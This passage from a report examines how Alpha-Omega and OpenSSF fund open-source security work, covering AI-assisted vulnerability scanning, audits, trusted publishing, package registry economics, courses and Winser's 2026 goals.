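The host organizations planned from the start for the work to continue after the engineers leave. The Rust Foundation said Finkelman would document his methods and the instructions he gives to AI models "so the work doesn't end with the contract". Drupal's team intends to leave working tools for the volunteers, and the Erlang foundation is building tools that let maintainers scan their own projects and manage more of the disclosure process.

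Documents and tools will make each report quicker to handle, but they can't replace paid staff time. Drupal published 106 advisories in October, the most in any of the five months, as the first six-month term neared its end. Without a renewal, its two reviewers would have gone back to doing this work unpaid while the workload was high. FreeBSD could lose its tools along with its staff, because the free access to AI models lasts only as long as the project.

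The Erlang foundation doesn't expect the workload to fall soon, though it might once engineers have fixed the old flaws. The foundation thinks new models will keep finding flaws that earlier ones missed. In September it warned that its grant would last only a few months and appealed to the companies and people who use Erlang to pay for the work themselves. By November Alpha-Omega had renewed the programme and still listed Erlang, so the foundation presumably has funding until around the spring of 2027.

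Farriss likewise called for lasting funding, controlled by the Drupal community, to pay release managers as well as security staff. That may be hard to arrange because Drupal's core maintainers were already short of money in November. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation wants to replace single large grants with contributions from many companies and individuals. Its public list of security projects includes a few companies as supporters, among them Ericsson, where Erlang began. But one project on the list was three-quarters finished and marked "More Funding Required".

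## Long-term security work for widely used projects

Alpha-Omega hopes that its grants will eventually make appeals like the Erlang foundation's unnecessary. It uses "sustainable security" to mean that a grant should start work that continues without the grant, because someone else pays or because the work has become a normal part of running the project. Michael Winser calls this being a "catalyst". He said on OpenSSF's podcast that he and his colleagues had considered early on making Alpha-Omega a global fund for everyone's security work, but decided against it. He said that even a billion dollars would not cover the work, and that a fund of that size would bring too much overhead.

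Winser also distinguished grants from sponsorship. In a March interview with the podcast Open Source Security (2026), he recalled a colleague's remark that sponsors mostly thank maintainers for work they have already done. Alpha-Omega, by contrast, wants its grants to pay for a change. It prefers "shovel ready" projects, with people and a plan already in place, so that the money doesn't sit in a foundation's account during recruitment.

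In the same interview, Winser said he no longer liked the phrase "critical open source project", though it appeared repeatedly in the statements about the March grant. Attempts to list such projects had either included everything or shown favouritism. The most obvious candidates, such as Kubernetes, already had their own security teams. Alpha-Omega now looks for places where a small change will affect many projects at once.

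### The four kinds of grant

**Staff** grants pay for security engineers at organisations that previously had nobody assigned specifically to security. They are among Alpha-Omega's most expensive grants, and they have been hard to end. Winser said he had wanted the organisations to take over the salaries within two or three years, but the economy made that difficult. Some have made more progress than others. He asks all of them to publish the share of their budget that goes to security, even if Alpha-Omega pays for all of it, so that other donors come to expect security spending.

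Alpha-Omega is funded one year at a time, so it keeps a year's money in reserve for staff posts. This lets it give a full year's notice before it stops paying for them. Winser thought that withdrawing the money after one year would be worse than never having given it. The promise of a year's notice doesn't seem to cover the engineers hired in 2026, who got six-month contracts.

Grants to package registries pay for security features that affect everyone who publishes or downloads packages there. Winser compares registries to app stores with far weaker protections. An attacker who took over PyPI, the Python registry, could reach an enormous number of programs without attacking each one.

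**Audits** often come before the other grants, because Alpha-Omega uses them to decide whether a project is ready for more help.

**Experiments** are for ideas that may fail. Dave Nalley of AWS told Alpha-Omega that it wasn't failing enough. In one earlier effort, Alpha-Omega worked with vendors on tools that automatically found and fixed flaws in many projects, but getting the projects to accept the fixes took more manual work. Winser compared this to sending a boat to the Pacific garbage patch, which comes back full of plastic without having changed anyone's behaviour, and the only lesson is that more boats are needed.

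That comparison is awkward for the March plan, which again aims to find and fix flaws in thousands of projects. This time, maintainers are supposed to run the tools themselves and keep using them. If outside engineers end up doing most of the scanning, Alpha-Omega will have returned to its earlier approach.

In a later experiment, "beach cleaning", better-funded projects are asked to look after the outside code they depend on. Another, described in Alpha-Omega's *Quarterly Report Q3 2025* (2025), uses an AI tool to check whether a flaw in one of a project's components affects the project, by tracing which parts of the code can reach the flaw. Maintainers could then publish the result once, in a format that security scanners can read, and spend less time telling users that the flaw doesn't affect them.

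### Why the audit comes first

When projects ask for money to build a new security feature, Alpha-Omega asks when they last had an audit. Some applicants reply that they don't need one. Winser told OpenSSF that a team's response to an audit, both immediately and over time, shows whether it is ready to improve its security.

This is a reasonable test because Alpha-Omega can see how the team responds to the problems an audit finds. If the team argues with every finding or does nothing for months, it would probably treat a resident engineer the same way. But a willing maintainer may also respond slowly for lack of time, so the test could exclude the small, overworked projects that Kroah-Hartman wanted to help.

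The Eclipse Foundation developed a short review called the "rapid security review". A reviewer runs some automatic checks, asks the project to fill in a form, talks briefly with the team and recommends one improvement. The reviewer and the project should each spend less than a couple of hours on it. According to the Eclipse Foundation (2025), it launched five of these reviews in early 2025 and identified dozens of other projects to review later.

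Rapid reviews also help explain how Alpha-Omega could afford just over 60 audits in 2025 for $1.25 million. Winser said that a full audit easily costs $100,000. At that price, the money would have paid for about 12, so most of the audits must have been much smaller. One programme that Alpha-Omega began that year combined full audits of seven projects, including the AI library PyTorch, with rapid reviews of more than 20 others. The entire March grant would pay for about 125 audits at Winser's price, compared with about 600 at the 2025 average.

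Rapid reviews are one of the few forms of direct help that could plausibly reach 10,000 projects. At two hours each, they would take reviewers 20,000 hours, or about ten years' work for one person. At $60 an hour, that comes to $1.2 million, less than a tenth of the grant. Winser hoped that AI would soon do 90% of a review. The maintainers would still have to make the recommended improvement, and a review this short will miss most flaws.

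### What the 2025 grants achieved

Alpha-Omega gave nearly $4.5 million in grants in 2024 and, by OpenSSF's count, $5.8 million to 14 projects in 2025. The March announcements cited these earlier grants as the reason to trust Alpha-Omega with more money.

AWS credited the 2025 funding with results at several organisations. The Rust Foundation introduced trusted publishing, a safer way to upload packages, and gained the right to assign its own CVE numbers. It also used Alpha-Omega's support to build its own security team, as it explained in *Strengthening Rust Security with Alpha-Omega* (2025).

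**Node.js** fixed two high-severity vulnerabilities. One could let an attacker on Windows reach files outside the permitted folder, and the other could let an attacker slow a program with specially chosen input. Node.js would surely have fixed both eventually, so the better evidence that the grant helped is that the project also automated parts of its security releases and expanded its threat model. Alpha-Omega reported that the team evaluated seven reports through HackerOne that quarter. The team received 65 in March 2026 alone, so the 2025 results come from a period with far fewer reports.

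At PyPI, a funded engineer dealt with a surge in malware reports and a phishing attack. Attackers could take over a maintainer's account by buying the expired domain used in the maintainer's email address. He also blocked this method, which protects even maintainers who don't know about it.

**FreeBSD** replaced version 3.0 of the encryption library OpenSSL with version 3.5 as part of the beach-cleaning work. Support for version 3.0 was due to end in 2026. Version 3.5 will receive security fixes until 2030, so FreeBSD will eventually need another similar upgrade.

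OpenSSF also counted six new threat models and 52 fixed vulnerabilities across more than 60 projects, an average of less than one fix per project. In October 2026, Drupal alone published more than twice as many advisories as there were fixes across all these projects. The 2025 grants mostly helped change how projects work, and there is much less evidence that they could clear a large queue of reports.

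### How trusted publishing works

Many projects publish new versions through an automated build service such as GitHub Actions. Traditionally, the maintainer creates an upload token, which works like a password, and stores it in the service's settings. The token may remain valid for years, and anyone who copies it can publish a malicious version under the project's name.

In October 2025, the security company Wiz found that developers had accidentally left publishing tokens for Open VSX, a registry of extensions for code editors, in public code. According to the Eclipse Foundation's *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025), a small number of the leaked tokens could have let attackers publish or change extensions.

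With trusted publishing, the maintainer tells the registry once which code repository and which release script may publish the package. When the script runs, the build service gives it a signed statement that identifies both. The script sends this statement to the registry, which checks the signature and compares the details with the maintainer's settings. If they match, the registry issues a short-lived upload token, so the maintainer has no permanent token that could leak.

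The method doesn't check whether the code is safe. An attacker who takes over a maintainer's GitHub account may be able to add malicious code and run the approved script, and the registry will accept the result. A project also gets little protection if it leaves its old tokens active.

PyPI was the first registry to offer trusted publishing. The Rust registry crates.io, npm and Microsoft's NuGet all added it in 2025, after working with OpenSSF on their security, and Alpha-Omega announced in autumn 2026 that Open VSX had it too. This is close to what Winser means by a catalyst, since the idea spread between registries and each new system keeps working after the engineers have built it. How much of the spread Alpha-Omega caused is less clear, because GitHub owns npm and Microsoft owns NuGet, and both companies could have paid for the work themselves.

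Trusted publishing prevents attackers from uploading malicious packages, but it won't reduce the number of vulnerability reports. The maintainers interviewed in March were worried about flaws in their own code and the people reporting them.

### Who should pay for package registries

Registries need money because their work grows with use. Once someone has written a library, another million users cost its author almost nothing, but a registry has to store more packages, serve more downloads and check for more malware. A registry's total cost rises while each download still costs very little, so Winser's statement that its cost per use "trends towards infinity" can't be literally true.

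Registries expect to serve over 10 trillion downloads in 2026, according to OpenSSF's *Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II* (2026). PyPI is adding nearly 900 packages a day, about two and a half times its rate in 2025. Winser estimated that perhaps 20 people, many of them volunteers, run all the registries, while Google wouldn't operate a single service with fewer than ten. Funding is flat or falling. Alpha-Omega's *The Economics of Package Registries and Why It Matters* reports that registries identified more than 845,000 malicious packages between 2019 and early 2025. The median time to remove one was nearly 39 hours, long enough for many people to install it.

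Winser objects to charging for downloads because companies would respond by keeping their own copies of packages, which would shrink the income. Donors already cover the downloads, since Fastly, a company that delivers web content, gives the bandwidth away, but no one donates security engineers' time on the same scale. Winser also argues that users would share paid subscriptions, and that charging maintainers would drive them to weaker alternatives.

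He therefore proposed that large companies treat registries as an ordinary business expense. He calculated that if every company with more than $1 billion in revenue and a meaningful use for registries paid $10,000 a year, they would raise about $100 million. Each of ten major registries would then get $10 million, roughly what he thought it needed to keep running and to improve its security. The total would equal a thousandth of a cent per download.

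The sum requires 10,000 companies to pay $10,000 each. That is 0.001% of revenue for a company that makes $1 billion, so the price shouldn't be an obstacle. Getting companies to pay for something they already have for free is harder. If one in ten agreed, each registry would get $1 million.

The next table compares his target with Alpha-Omega's funding. The registry share of the March grant is an estimate that assumes Alpha-Omega receives the whole grant and divides it as it did its 2025 spending.

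| Source of money | Amount | How long it would run ten registries |
|---|---|---|
| Winser's proposed fees | $100 million a year | One year |
| The whole March grant | $12.5 million | About six and a half weeks |
| Registry share of the March grant | About $3.1 million | About 11 days |
| Alpha-Omega's registry spending in 2025 | $1.75 million | About six days |

The grant can't fix the registries' finances, and Alpha-Omega has said that philanthropy won't be enough. But donations can pay for particular improvements, as they did at Open VSX. According to Alpha-Omega's *Case Study*, Open VSX used to publish extensions first and investigate complaints later. It now checks new extensions for misleading names, leaked passwords and malware before anyone can download them. Two AI coding tools, Amazon's Kiro and Google's Antigravity, rely on Open VSX, so both companies, which donated to the March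 grant, benefit directly from this work.

Open VSX also shows that a failure may persuade companies to pay for a project they depend on. Winser said it had been an abandoned project with a single maintainer. When its storage failed, companies whose products relied on it realised that supporting it would cost them very little.

Registries have since moved a little closer to charging. After a joint statement in September 2025, they formed a working group to find lasting sources of income, and in May 2026 they called for commercial users to become "paying customers". They have not agreed on a common price. A member of the OCaml programming language's forum called the title of Winser's talk, *The terrible economics of package registries and how to fix them*, "a bit dishonest" because the talk didn't really explain how to fix them. Winser told Open Source Security that he had held back his opinions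 during the discussions.

### OpenSSF's standards, mentoring and courses

OpenSSF's long-term work is mostly shared standards and teaching. In 2025, its Technical Advisory Council funded 14 initiatives with about $660,000 in total. Six of them concerned SLSA, a standard for showing where software came from and how it was built. Like trusted publishing, SLSA mainly protects against tampering.

The Open Source Project Security Baseline, a checklist with three levels of difficulty, can help maintainers facing vulnerability reports. It covers subjects such as logging in securely and handling vulnerabilities. The Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Notes Quarter of Growth with New Members, Added AI Security Resources* says that the Security Slam 2026 event led dozens of projects to meet the Baseline and publish their first formal threat models, which should save them time on triage.

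Mentoring could also help by producing more maintainers. Four people completed OpenSSF's programme in the summer of 2025. OpenSSF's *Apply Now* (2026) quotes a mentor who says that two of the three mentees from the previous round became maintainers of the project they had worked on. That rate is impressive, but the numbers are very small. The next round, from January to April 2027, offers places on nine projects, all of them security tools typical of OpenSSF rather than overstretched libraries.

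One of the mentees will build an AI system that finds or fixes flaws, using a framework from the team that won the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government competition that ended in August 2025. Of the flaws the organisers had planted for the final, the competing systems found 54 and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws and patched 11. OpenSSF advised the organisers and helped report the real flaws to the projects.

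By December 2026, OpenSSF was also offering a free course called *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a month after OpenSSF (2026) announced a guide on the same subject. Neither has a documented link to the March grant, but both match the promise made with the grant to teach maintainers to use AI. An earlier OpenSSF course, on writing software securely with AI, had 335 enrolments in its first two weeks, which shows some demand. However, maintainers who already spend every evening on reports will struggle to find time for a course.

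### Winser's goals for the end of 2026

On OpenSSF's podcast, Winser set two goals for the end of the year. He wanted 10,000 projects in a "trust graph", a network in which Alpha-Omega and the projects know each other. The projects would get early access to new AI capabilities, so they could fix the flaws a new model finds before everyone else can use it. He also wanted 100,000 maintainers to start learning about these tools, through workshops and at their own pace. This is an easier goal than the March promise, which was for 100,000 maintainers to use the tools effectively.

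He called these "big hand wavy goals". He said 20% would satisfy him, which comes to 2,000 projects and 20,000 maintainers. The interview appeared in July 2026, but he and Robinson may have recorded it earlier, since they didn't mention the start of the engineer programme in May or Claude Mythos Preview. He may therefore have stated the goals when he still had most of the year to reach them.

Neither Alpha-Omega nor OpenSSF appears to have published a count for either goal. The engineers working on Rust and Erlang had together scanned about 300 packages by early September, 15% of the 2,000. Other ecosystems will have added to that total, but a scan by an engineer doesn't mean the package's maintainer had early access to a model.

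Early access has come mostly from the AI companies. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Anthropic's Project Glasswing had participants from more than a dozen countries by June. In October, Anthropic (2026) opened a larger programme with three levels of access, and security professionals can apply. This could reach many more people, though a volunteer who maintains an image library may not count as a security professional.

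Progress towards the target of 100,000 maintainers is even harder to judge. OpenSSF's courses had nearly 20,000 enrolments in 2025, which is close to 20% of the target, but over a quarter were for a course on the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, and one person can enrol in several courses. OpenSSF won't know when it has reached 20,000 maintainers unless it asks people whether they are maintainers.

### How Alpha-Omega measures its impact

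Winser said Alpha-Omega relies on anecdotes, but it also has its grantees' public monthly reports, which he regards as evidence of security work that wasn't happening before. Alpha-Omega also asks grantees to report on the results at the end of the year or perhaps every quarter.

Public reports on grantees' work are better evidence than anecdotes chosen for a press release, because anyone can follow a grantee from month to month and notice if a promised feature never appears. Readers can also calculate from Alpha-Omega's summary for the third quarter of 2025 that the Eclipse Foundation took 51 days to fix a vulnerability in how Open VSX published extensions. The foundation also switched off 81 extensions as a precaution.

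But much of the same summary concerns talks, meetings and plans. Readers can learn that an engineer was busy, and often what he built, but rarely whether users became safer. The grantees also write the reports themselves, knowing that Alpha-Omega's informal rule is "make us want to do this again", so they have a reason to choose their best stories.

Winser defended the lack of numbers by comparing the task to measuring developers' productivity, which he called "a very dangerous road". He has a point, since engineers paid by the number of CVEs could easily produce more of them, but many useful figures don't rate individual engineers. The Open VSX case study claims a "significant reduction" in the ways someone could attack the registry's own systems, but gives no figures. Now that Open VSX has trusted publishing, the Eclipse Foundation could report each month what share of new extensions are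 still published using a permanent token.
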